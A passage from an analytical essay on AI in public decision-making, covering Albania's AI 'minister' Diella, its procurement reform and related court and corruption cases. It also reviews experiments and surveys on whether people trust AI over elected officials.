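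He said this on 17 November, the date Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) gives for the presentation of a new model of centralised procurement. Under this model, ministries will plan and make purchases through a specialised state buyer, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, which has help from the United Nations' procurement office. Rama's speech, published in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, gave AI several jobs:

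- It will analyse risks and help to draft the tender documents.
- It will keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates in order to bid.
- It will supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and scoring of bids.

People will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to focus on a range of procurement processes. According to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand and that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen".

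This is hybrid decision-making, at least on paper. How much the officials decide will depend on what happens when one of them disagrees with the system. An official who can change a score by writing down her reasons still makes the decision. But if changing a score gets her investigated and accepting it never does, she will learn to accept it, and the software will in effect choose the winner.

### The case for removing officials' discretion

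Rama's main argument for using AI is that Albania is "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody and even people who want to deal fairly find it difficult. He says technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals.

An official who scores bids can steer a contract to a relative. Suppose a ministry wants a new school roof and awards 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The official's cousin bids €100,000 and a stranger bids €90,000. The stranger's bid is the lowest, so it gets all 60 points for price, and the cousin's gets 60 × 90/100, or 54. The official then gives the cousin 38 points for quality and the stranger 31. The cousin wins by 92 points to 91, and the roof costs €10,000 more than it had to. It would be hard to prove that the quality scores were dishonest. The official could also have required a type of tile that only the cousin stocks, or rejected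 the stranger's bid over an expired tax certificate.

AI could make this kind of favouritism harder. If the state reads the tax record from its own register, the official can no longer use a missing certificate as an excuse. A system that has processed thousands of tenders could flag an odd tile requirement, and one that scores every bid against the same written criteria would give the official less room to favour his cousin. It would also leave a record that the stranger could use in an appeal. The AI doesn't need wisdom or authority of its own to do any of this, so the proposal is more reasonable than the title of minister suggests.

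The software would not stop every kind of fraud, though. A roofer who threatens his rival into staying out of the competition leaves nothing in the documents for it to find. Someone who writes the criteria or maintains the system could also help the cousin, without ever meeting him, by shifting the quality scores a few points, and could do the same in every tender in the country. Centralised software therefore leaves fewer people worth bribing, but makes each of them worth a much larger bribe.

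### Corruption charges at the agency that built Diella

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs the state's digital systems. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, as part of an investigation into tenders for digital infrastructure and services.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the case, drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and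 her deputy, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The investigation was continuing, and no one had been indicted or convicted.

Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the charges are not evidence that anybody tampered with it. They do bear on Rama's argument about cousins. If the allegations are true, corruption had reached the people in charge of the state's computers, and using software to make decisions would have shifted discretion from ministries towards those people. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports Rama's defence of the agency, which is that its digital services ended the queues at public offices and cut costs for families and businesses. That may well be true, and it is a fair argument for the agency's competence, but the prosecutors are questioning its honesty.

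Prosecutors were also investigating the deputy prime minister, whom they accused of breaking the rules on equal treatment in public tenders. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from her duties, a ruling Rama criticised. That month, protesters outside his office demanded his resignation. El País reported that Albanians' scepticism about Diella turned to indignation after the arrests at AKSHI, although the protests were about corruption across the government.

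The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, also sued over their use. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed their use for one year, and only for the assistant on e-Albania. She learned of Diella's promotion to minister when she watched the cabinet presentation, and strangers have since called her "Minister Diella". She asked a court to suspend the use of her likeness and sought €1 million in damages. The government says that the claim has no basis. Although the dispute isn't about tenders, it bears on whether the government keeps to the terms of its own contracts, which Diella is supposed to help guarantee.

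Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a system presented as a cure for human corruption inevitably loses credibility when the institution managing it faces accusations. This is plausible, but press accounts of the damage rely on interviews with politicians, academics and activists, whose views may differ from those of most Albanians.

### The constitutional case

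The opposition Democratic Party's main objection to Diella was that a machine cannot answer for its decisions. Its members asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic member of parliament, told El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought the greater danger was political. Albanians still argue about whether their elections are free, and in his view they were now hearing that pure intelligence made parliamentary control unnecessary.

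Thirty-nine Democratic members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution. The judges considered the case on 26 May 2026 and met again on 2 June, when many people expected a ruling. A majority rejected the request on 8 October, and the decrees stayed in force.

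The court reached this result without deciding whether an AI system may be a minister. Its notice, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints, considered each of the powers under which it might have heard the case:

- The court can review general rules, but these decrees gave a responsibility to one named person, the prime minister.
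- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute and it had not harmed their own powers.
- It can review whether an official is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

The opposition had always said that Diella could not be a minister, and the court agreed that legally it was not one, so the judges had no appointment to strike down. In their full reasoning, published on 9 November, they describe Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Eight days later, the avatar introduced the procurement reform, and the Albanian press was still calling it a minister.

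Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), they wanted the court to rule on the substance, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They rejected the view that presenting Diella as a minister was only a matter of image. They have a point, since the title affects who people think is in charge even if it has no legal force.

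The majority did set limits on AI in government, ruling that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the official or body that holds the power by law always remains responsible and cannot use technology as an excuse. The judges also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

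This answers the opposition's question about whom to arrest, because whoever signs the contract remains responsible for it. It is less helpful when the official has followed a recommendation in good faith. If the software gives the cousin the higher score because somebody altered its settings, the official who signs is responsible in law, even though she did nothing corrupt and may have had no means of noticing. The person who altered the settings is guilty, but finding him requires a record of who changed what, and investigators independent of the agency that keeps the record.

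### What the case can show about authority earned by results

The argument that AI could earn authority by performing better requires it to produce better results and people to credit it for them. Diella has not yet done this in procurement. In El País, Andi Hoxhaj, a law scholar at King's College London, said it was too early to assess Diella properly, and at the November presentation the government was still preparing to build the system. The distrust so far therefore cannot show that good results fail to win people over. It is also weak evidence of hostility to AI in itself, because the opposition had already rejected the election that produced the government.

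Albania has some evidence of results achieved by people. In his November speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without a competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, against 32.3% in the European Union. He credited none of this to AI. He chose the figures himself, and a low share of single bids does not prove honest competition, since colluding firms can submit losing bids for show. Rama complained that one scandal seriously harms the system's reputation while its successes go unnoticed, and compared this with a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

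If he is right, good performance in procurement earns little trust, whoever is responsible for it. A citizen can see that e-Albania has issued her certificate, but not that a road would have cost more under a rigged tender. An AI system that made tenders less corrupt would have the same problem. It might also expose more fraud at first, making procurement look worse while it was improving.

Public trust in Diella's impartiality could also win acceptance for the government, because the decree put the system under the prime minister and officials still make the decisions. The writer Fatos Lubonja, who spent 17 years in prison under Albania's communist dictatorship, told El País that Rama needs the approval of Western governments and knows how to give them what they want. He was talking about Rama's politics generally, but an anti-corruption minister that attracts praise abroad would fit his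 description.

Researchers could test the system once AI is handling tenders. If some public bodies adopted it before others, researchers could compare their prices, numbers of bidders and single-bid contracts before and after the change. Rama hopes people will come to believe that there are "rightful winners and deserving losers", after a period in which the losers check every page. This is a demanding but good standard, because winners rarely need persuading that a tender was fair. The number of appeals would not reliably measure whether it had been met. Appeals would fall if losing firms had come to trust the system, but also if they had given up on it or if somebody had threatened them, as prosecutors suspect happened at AKSHI.

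## Experiments on government decisions made by people and by AI

Albania has a virtual minister but no record of AI-run procurement, so nobody knows how Albanians would respond if AI ran procurement well. Researchers elsewhere have run experiments, typically by randomly splitting several hundred people into groups and giving each group a short written scenario, or vignette, about the same government decision. The vignettes differ only in who makes the decision, or how, so any large difference between the groups' answers should come from that.

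### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Research on the idea behind these experiments goes back to at least the 1980s, when the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that an officer or judge had treated them fairly had more respect afterwards for the authorities' right to decide, and the treatment mattered more than whether they got the outcome they wanted. By fair treatment they mostly meant that they had been able to tell their side, and that the official had been honest, neutral and polite.

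If people judge machines in the same way, they may accept an accurate AI system less readily than its designers expect. A woman who has lost a claim for disability benefit can tell whether anybody listened to her, even though she cannot see that the system gets 97% of cases right.

People who win may remember a fair hearing because they won, which weakens Tyler's evidence. The Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues ran many experiments to separate the effect of fair procedure from the effect of winning. They concluded that fair procedure helps, but that getting the outcome one wanted matters far more, and that governments can do little through procedure to make people accept decisions they dislike.

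Esaiasson's conclusion does not necessarily favour an AI-run institution, because better decisions may not please more people. Scharpf's point about zero-sum conflicts applies here too. If five firms bid for a road contract, a more accurate system may choose a different winner, but four firms will still be disappointed.

AI might still help people accept decisions that go against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their own experience of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences alongside the predicted support for a policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 participants each faced a decision that went against their stated preference. Using the display increased their trust, their understanding of other people's views and their sense that the decision was legitimate. The sample was small,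 and the AI helped people learn about one another's experiences, which is a more modest role than making the decision.

### An EU budget set by politicians, by AI or by both

Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports one of the first experiments to measure input, throughput and output legitimacy separately. In April 2019 they recruited 572 people from a German panel of unpaid volunteers. Each person read about 250 words on how the European Union divides its annual budget of €160 billion, with a pie chart of the spending. In one version, EU politicians decided alone, as they do now. In another, an AI system decided alone. In the third, a hybrid, the system suggested a budget and the politicians passed it. The last two versions described the process as only a possibility.

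Respondents then rated a series of statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree):

- **Input:** all citizens could take part in the process, and people like me could voice opinions and influence it.
- **Throughput:** the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. This is narrower than Schmidt's idea of throughput, since it leaves out accountability and transparency.
- **Output, goals:** the process could achieve the Union's stated aims, such as protecting the environment and making the economy more competitive.
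- **Output, acceptance:** I accept the decision, agree with it and am satisfied with it.

The table shows how many points higher or lower each of the two AI versions scored than the version with politicians alone, on roughly the same five-point scale.

| Measure | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Output, goals | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
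| Output, acceptance | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

Politicians scored highest on input but averaged only 1.90 out of 5, so respondents also rated their own influence over the existing system low. The hybrid version matched the politicians on every other measure. AI alone had the lowest average on every measure, although its score for achieving goals was statistically indistinguishable from the hybrid's.

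These differences are modest. If we picked one person at random from the politicians group and another from the AI-only group, the person who read about politicians would give the higher rating on input, where the gap was widest, about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had made no difference. On throughput and acceptance, the figure would be under 60%.

Starke and Lünich expected people to rate AI higher than politicians on achieving goals, but people rated it lower. Every group saw the same pie chart, so people thought an identical budget was less likely to work if software had chosen it. This matters for the argument that AI could earn authority by performing better, because how well an institution appears to perform can depend on what people already think of it.

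But the text gave respondents no evidence that the AI was good at budgeting, such as forecasts that had come true or a comparison with past budgets. Doubting an untested AI is sensible, and we can't tell from this whether the same people would still doubt one that had produced ten successful budgets. The respondents were also volunteers from a single country, 59% of them had a degree, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT made conversational AI familiar to the public.

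### Choosing sites for wind turbines

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a later experiment by the same researchers, on a more concrete decision and with a broader sample. They ran it in the summer of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy supplies an urgent problem in Germany. They surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas to match the population on age, gender and education. Half read that an AI system would propose sites for wind turbines, using technical data and information about local residents and how far they accepted turbines. The other half read that a citizens' council would propose the sites. In both versions the regional authority had the final say.

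The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher than the AI on input, and there was no detectable difference on throughput or on either measure of output. This result is better for AI than it looks, because German planners do not routinely consult citizens' councils, so the AI came close to a human arrangement that gave people more of a voice than they usually get. The experiment therefore compares two ways of consulting the public as much as it compares AI with people.

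The other measures may have shown no difference because respondents evidently pictured a lot of software in both versions, which would have weakened the contrast. Asked how large a part technology played in the process, the AI groups gave about 3.6 out of 5 and the council groups about 3.2.

Half of each group also read a quotation from the economics minister that presented energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. The quotation had no detectable effect, although emergencies might be expected to make people more willing to hand decisions to an efficient machine. But respondents who did not read it already saw some threat to national security, so the quotation may not have made those who read it much more alarmed.

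People's views of wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. After allowing for age, trust in politicians and similar factors, people whose attitude to wind power was one point warmer on a five-point scale rated the decision 0.88 points more favourably. Replacing the council with AI did not reliably change the rating. Views of wind power were not randomly assigned, so the comparison between people with different views is less secure than the experimental comparison between AI and the council, but it fits Esaiasson's finding that people mostly accept decisions they like.

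### Faster services and a feeling of lost control

Neither German experiment described an AI that did the job better than people. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did so in a study of 1,201 people in Britain, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. They started from principal-agent theory, which is about what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. They picked out three problems that arise when the agent is an AI system:

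- **Assessability** is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency** is whether the government could take the task back, or has lost the staff and skills to do so.
- **Contestability** is whether people can effectively challenge a decision.

The researchers suspected that AI in government could fail because of its early success. Faster services would win support, which would encourage governments to delegate more to AI, and people would notice the problems only after that.

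Each participant read three vignettes in random order, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each vignette had five versions, and the one a participant read was chosen at random. One version described officials or judges doing the work. Another described an AI system and its benefits, such as checking a tax return in seconds and paying refunds sooner. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about one of the problems. In the tax vignette's paragraph on dependency, the agency had laid off its auditors, and nobody left could find the cause when the AI made mistakes with self-employed people's returns. In the paragraph on contestability, overworked officials signed whatever the AI produced and the AI also handled the first round of objections, so citizens had to go to court to reach a human. In the paragraph on assessability, the manufacturer refused to say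 how it had trained the system, and the system gave no reasons for its decisions.

After each vignette, participants rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The two about trust were that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. The other two measured loss of control, and one of them was about decisions "made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

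| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or judges | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus lack of contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus lack of assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. Adding one paragraph about any of the three problems lowered trust to about a point below the version with benefits alone, and half a point below the version with officials.

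The rise in trust is the best experimental evidence here for the first two steps of the argument, in which an AI-run institution delivers better results and people give it credit for them. But it is easy to overstate, because one of the two trust statements was about making quick and good decisions, and people who have just read that refunds now arrive faster will agree with it more. The comparison also favored the AI, since the tax officials in the vignette were slow and made mistakes out of boredom, and the judges were tired and inconsistent. A well-run human office might have raised trust by the same half point.

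The drop in trust is also hard to attribute to AI alone. No participant read about a human office with the same faults, such as a ministry that kept its criteria secret or had lost everyone who understood them. People would presumably distrust that ministry too. The paragraphs were strongly worded, and one ended by describing a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The study still shows that benefits do not make people overlook these faults, at least when somebody points them out.

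Welfare was a partial exception. The AI's benefits raised trust by 0.67 points there, the largest gain of the three subjects. When the text added that the state could not take the work back, or that claimants could hardly challenge a decision, trust was 0.24 or 0.20 points lower than for human officials, differences small enough to be chance. Trust was reliably lower only for the AI that nobody could understand. The human welfare office in the vignette took four to six weeks to handle a claim, while the AI often approved simple cases within a day, and people may be willing to overlook a lot for that speed. But in all three versions with a problem, the feeling of lost control was more than a point higher than with human officials. Respondents seem able to trust an AI system about as much as human officials while feeling much more powerless under it.

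The study also asked whether the government should use more AI, less AI or the same amount. After reading about human officials, 45% wanted more. Based on the researchers' fitted models, the share works out at about 55% for welfare, 45% for tax and 32% for bail, where the decision could put somebody in jail. Only 23% wanted more after reading about AI's benefits, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a change in attitude, because the government in that vignette was already using AI. After reading about one of the problems, 66% to 70% wanted less.

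Wuttke and colleagues read their results as a sign of failure by success, in which trust won by early results would fade as people learned more. That would weaken the last step of the argument about earned authority. Their experiment imitates this process but cannot observe it, because different people read the different versions. Somebody who has received fast refunds for five years may react less strongly to news that auditors were made redundant than somebody who learns of both at once. The long-time recipient might also react more strongly, if she feels the government has misled her.

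### Whether a person can overrule the AI

Together, the German and British experiments suggest that people value human approval of AI decisions as long as they believe that someone thought about the decision before approving it. In Starke and Lünich's hybrid version, the politicians merely passed what the AI suggested, yet respondents found the process as fair and appropriate as one run entirely by politicians. In the British vignettes on contestability, officials also signed the AI's decisions, but respondents read that the officials had no time to check them, and trust fell sharply. The comparison is rough because the studies used different countries, questions and decisions.

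A council that approves everything an AI system suggests could keep its standing for a while, because few residents will know how often councillors disagree with the system. Sahoo's "legitimacy laundering" depends on residents not knowing this.

Research on users of algorithms supports the same conclusion. Starke and Lünich cite the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But that finding concerns the person operating the system. A claimant who has lost her benefit may not be comforted that an official could have adjusted the result by a few points, because what matters to her is whether the official will look at her case again.

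These results do not show whether people value appeals for their own sake or because appeals catch errors. If people only want mistakes corrected, a more accurate AI will need fewer appeals, and its results could eventually replace much of the procedure. Accuracy will not satisfy people who want somebody to answer to them. The British vignettes cannot separate these two motives, because participants read that wrong decisions were going uncorrected. A clearer test would describe two systems and state their error rates, one almost always right but with no appeal, and the other wrong more often but with an appeal to a person.

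### Results that favour AI

AI has done better in some other experiments, several of which Lünich and colleagues review. In a study set in the American tax service, Ingrams and colleagues found that people thought AI more competent than human officials but less sincere and benevolent. Waldman and Martin found that mistakes by people damaged legitimacy more than mistakes by algorithms did. Other studies found the reverse, with people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a poor choice. The research on fairness is just as mixed. One plausible reason is that people's judgments depend on the decision and on which human would otherwise make it.

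An experiment on race illustrates the second reason. Researchers asked people to choose between decision-makers whose features varied at random, including whether each was an AI system or a public official of a particular race. Respondents preferred officials from racial minorities to AI, and minority respondents did so most strongly. But minority respondents had no clear preference between AI and an official from a group other than their own. People who expect unfair treatment from the existing human institution have less reason to defend it.

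The choice of comparison can also change what people think of human decision-makers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment on recruitment, with more than 11,000 respondents in eight European countries. Respondents became more critical of human recruiters after thinking about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI after thinking about discrimination by human recruiters. Professor Stoeckel, the political scientist behind the work, thinks the results could apply to governments too.

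If he is right, human institutions could lose standing simply because an AI alternative exists, before it has produced any results. Residents might start to question whether their planning officer is consistent once a neighbouring town uses software for the same decisions. But this experiment measured criticism of human decision-makers, and more critical citizens may want better officials, stricter rules or a different government rather than AI.

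Claims about accuracy seem to persuade people. In early 2023, researchers hired American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to classify experts' comments. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI, some read mostly worried ones, and some read about fashion. Several days later, the workers took a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. Compared with the fashion group, those who had read the hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read the worried comments were 8 points less likely. Sceptics' views shifted too. When the researchers asked which hopeful comment had been most convincing, 26% chose one about AI's accuracy and 7% chose one about human judges being emotional or tired.

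The comments changed views about food stamps and homeless shelters, but had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. This roughly fits Scharpf's ranking of decisions, in which claims about results carry less weight when the state is about to do something serious to a particular person.

### Reading about AI and living with it

Almost all participants in these experiments were responding to imagined decisions. Nobody in Wuttke and colleagues' sample had received a tax refund sooner, or lost one, because of AI. Imagined benefits probably affect people less than real ones, which would make the experiments underestimate how much support good results can earn. Imagined harms may also affect people less. No vignette could have produced a reaction like the one in the Netherlands, where an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits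 helped to produce false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Mechanical Turk study is a rare attempt to give people some real experience of such decisions. Workers could be given one of two jobs, and most wanted the one that paid three dollars instead of one. A message told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid job, but the researchers had assigned everyone at random. Workers who were told an algorithm had chosen their job were less satisfied and put less effort into the task. Their views on using AI in public policy did not change, whether or not they got the job they wanted.

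This result casts some doubt on the idea that good experiences will lead people to accept AI's authority. A few sentences from experts changed the workers' opinions about government more than a decision about their own pay did. People may not connect a private employer's software with the work of the state, in which case an AI system would have to build its reputation separately in tax, welfare and every other field. The test was weak, though, because it involved only one decision by one employer, about two dollars, and the algorithm did not perform better than the human staff. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so workers asked the same question in 2026 will have far more experience of AI.

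The experiments also covered only short periods. Wuttke and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each vignette, and the workers' last survey came about a week after their task. Specific support can appear that quickly, but a single survey cannot detect diffuse support. Participants were never asked whom they would side with if an elected body and an AI system gave them conflicting instructions, which is the question that distinguishes approval from allegiance.

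A government with a long backlog could run a better test. Suppose Northbank's council has 2,000 applications for flood-repair grants and randomly assigns half to an AI-run office and half to its own staff, with the same right of appeal. Researchers could survey both groups every year, comparing winners with winners and losers with losers. At some point one of the offices would make a serious mistake and the local paper would report it. If it were the AI-run office, its applicants might still want the council to fix the system and keep it, in which case their support would have outlasted a bad result. Or they might want the grants decided by people they can vote out.

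## Surveys comparing trust in AI with trust in elected representatives

Participants in those experiments each reacted to one or a few imagined decisions. Pollsters have asked more directly whether people would rather have AI govern them than their current politicians. Some results made startling headlines, but the poll questions often didn't fully support them.

### From a quarter of Europeans to a half

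In January 2019, the IE Center for the Governance of Change, at IE University in Spain, surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries. According to its report, *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), 25% were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an artificial intelligence "make important decisions about the running of the country". The university's press release, *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* both described this as a preference for AI over politicians. But the question did not mention politicians, so a respondent could say yes and still expect ministers to make most decisions or to overrule the AI.

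Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. With about 300 respondents per country, these figures have a margin of error of roughly five points, so the Dutch result is clearly unusual, but the gap between Germany (31%) and France (25%) could be chance. The eight national figures average 29%, which is higher than the headline figure, perhaps because the headline figure counts people who skipped the question. The respondents also belonged to a paid online panel, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the general population.

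Diego Rubio, who directed the centre, linked the result to people's growing mistrust of governments and politicians. He and his co-author Carlos Lastra saw a paradox in the survey, because 72% of respondents also wanted governments to limit how many jobs businesses could give to machines. The two findings may not conflict, since the 25% and the 72% could be entirely different people.

In 2021 the centre surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the United States and China. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that 51% of Europeans supported cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. More than 60% of people aged 25 to 34 did. The university announced this result under the title *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

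Support for AI in government had not necessarily doubled in two years, because the centre had changed the question. The new question combined two proposals, having fewer politicians and giving their seats to an algorithm, and people who dislike politicians may support the first regardless of who gets the seats. An algorithm with only some of the seats in a parliament can also be outvoted, which makes it less alarming than one that runs a country. Opinion also differed widely between countries. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), 69% of British respondents opposed the idea, as did 56% of the Dutch, who had been the most supportive in 2019.

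Europeans appear more cautious in later rounds. In the IE Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2023*, 88% hoped the European Union would actively guide technological innovation, and people trusted the Union more than their own governments to regulate AI. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, a survey of ten countries, 81% would not trust AI to manage their personal finances, and 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

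The question about the boss is closer to the argument about earned authority than the more famous questions are, because in it the AI performs better. A boss also has some of the powers of a government, such as assigning burdens and punishing people. But respondents had only two options, and "flawless" may have made the AI sound cold or unforgiving. Some of the 90% might have preferred a human boss with an AI adviser.

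### Whom people trust in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* compare AI with politicians more directly. The Project gathers public opinion on AI for governments and AI companies. In each round it recruits about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries through Prolific, which also supplied the British experiment's participants. Participants spend 15 minutes to an hour on the website Remesh, where they answer set questions, write their own statements and vote on each other's.

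In the third (986 people, March 2025), fourth (1,058, May) and sixth (1,032, August) rounds, the Project asked people how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The table compiles the Project's published ranking of trust, with percentages from different rounds in 2025.

| Person or institution | Share who trust them |
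|---|---|
| Family doctors | Highest of all |
| Public research institutions | Higher than chatbots |
| AI chatbots | 55–58% |
| Faith and community leaders | 44% |
| AI companies | 34–35% |
| Elected representatives | 28% |
| Civil servants | Among the lowest |

People might rank chatbots above representatives because chatbots, like family doctors, deal with one person at a time, rather than because they think chatbots would govern better. Representatives, unlike chatbots, have to choose between people when they set taxes or route roads, and some of those people will correctly conclude that their representative did not act in their best interests. If a chatbot had to allocate places at a popular school, it would disappoint as many parents as an official would. This doesn't explain every ranking, since faith leaders also help people one at a time but rank lower than chatbots.

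The gap of about 20 points in trust between chatbots and the companies that make them is also inexact, because the questions differed. According to the Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated chatbots on acting in their best interests but companies on doing "what is right". A company could do what is right and still disappoint a particular customer. But Zarinah Agnew, the Project's research director, reports that 36.9% distrust AI companies and 15.5% distrust chatbots, a difference that the wording probably does not fully explain.

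### Where the figures of 37% and 58% come from

The Project has published two different figures for the share of people who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58%. Its index report for the same year, *How the World Lives with AI*, gives 37%, and reports 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives.

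Results from the fourth round resolve most of this. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% said the same of elected officials, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) also describes the 58% and the 28% as answers about trust. In the sixth round, 38% again thought AI would decide better. The review therefore almost certainly attached the 58% to the wrong question. It also counts over 10,000 participants in six rounds, whereas the Project's own methodological paper counts about 7,500 in seven, so the review seems to be the less careful document.

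The index report's wording is also slightly inaccurate. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, it doesn't follow that 58% trust the chatbot *more*. The share who trust only the chatbot could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts their representatives also trusts a chatbot, to 58%, if no one trusts both. The exact figure can only be worked out from individual answers.

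### Thinking that AI would decide better, and wanting it to decide

In its ninth survey round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Of these, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, almost the same share as in 2025, although AI systems had improved a great deal since then. If people inferred from better chatbots that AI would also govern better, the share should have risen.

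The Project also asked how people would most like their community to make its decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. So at least about nine in ten of those who thought AI would decide better than their representatives did not want it to decide.

Only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide on their behalf, but only 8.4% chose to have a human do so, which is how most communities with a council already work. Presumably many more than 8.4% tolerate their councils. People can like the idea of deciding everything themselves without wanting to spend the time it would take, so the 3.7% may also understate how many would tolerate an AI. Among the 12% who were willing to let anyone else decide, about three in ten picked the AI.

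The answers about particular powers are harder to explain away. Asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. About two-thirds of respondents seem to apply something like the minimum input score in the Northbank example to lawmaking, so better results would not be enough for them. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a participant who argued that people should make the decisions because "we humans are the ones affected".

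People were much more willing to let AI apply rules than make them. In one question, 33.0% would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. That is about nine times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them, although the two questions offered different alternatives. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% wanted help from an AI and 27.2% wanted it from a human, and the gap was similar for decisions on spending local taxes. But only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified among residents. If these answers hold up in practice, AI could take over a good deal of administration with public approval while elected bodies keep the power to legislate, much as they do with a national regulator.

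The Project calls AI that decides for people "democratic surrender" and AI that helps them decide "democratic empowerment", but concedes that the line between them is blurred. For example, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI writing their arguments and 26.6% with an AI presenting them, but only 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place. The Project also doubts that more information is enough, because 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say is that their view will not change anything. An AI could explain a budget well to these people without giving them any more influence over it.

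### How far the Global Dialogues represent the world

The Project calls the dialogues a "representative sample of the globe" in its index report, but its account of the ninth round describes limits to the sample. All participants had reliable internet access and were registered with Prolific, 67% were under 35, and they tended to live in cities and spend a lot of time online.

The age mix of a sample could affect the result quite a lot. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 42% of people under 35 and 26% of older people think AI would decide better than their representatives. In a sample where 67% are under 35, the total would be 0.67 × 42 + 0.33 × 26, or about 37%, as in the ninth round. If only 40% of the world's adults are under 35, the figure for all adults would be about 32%.

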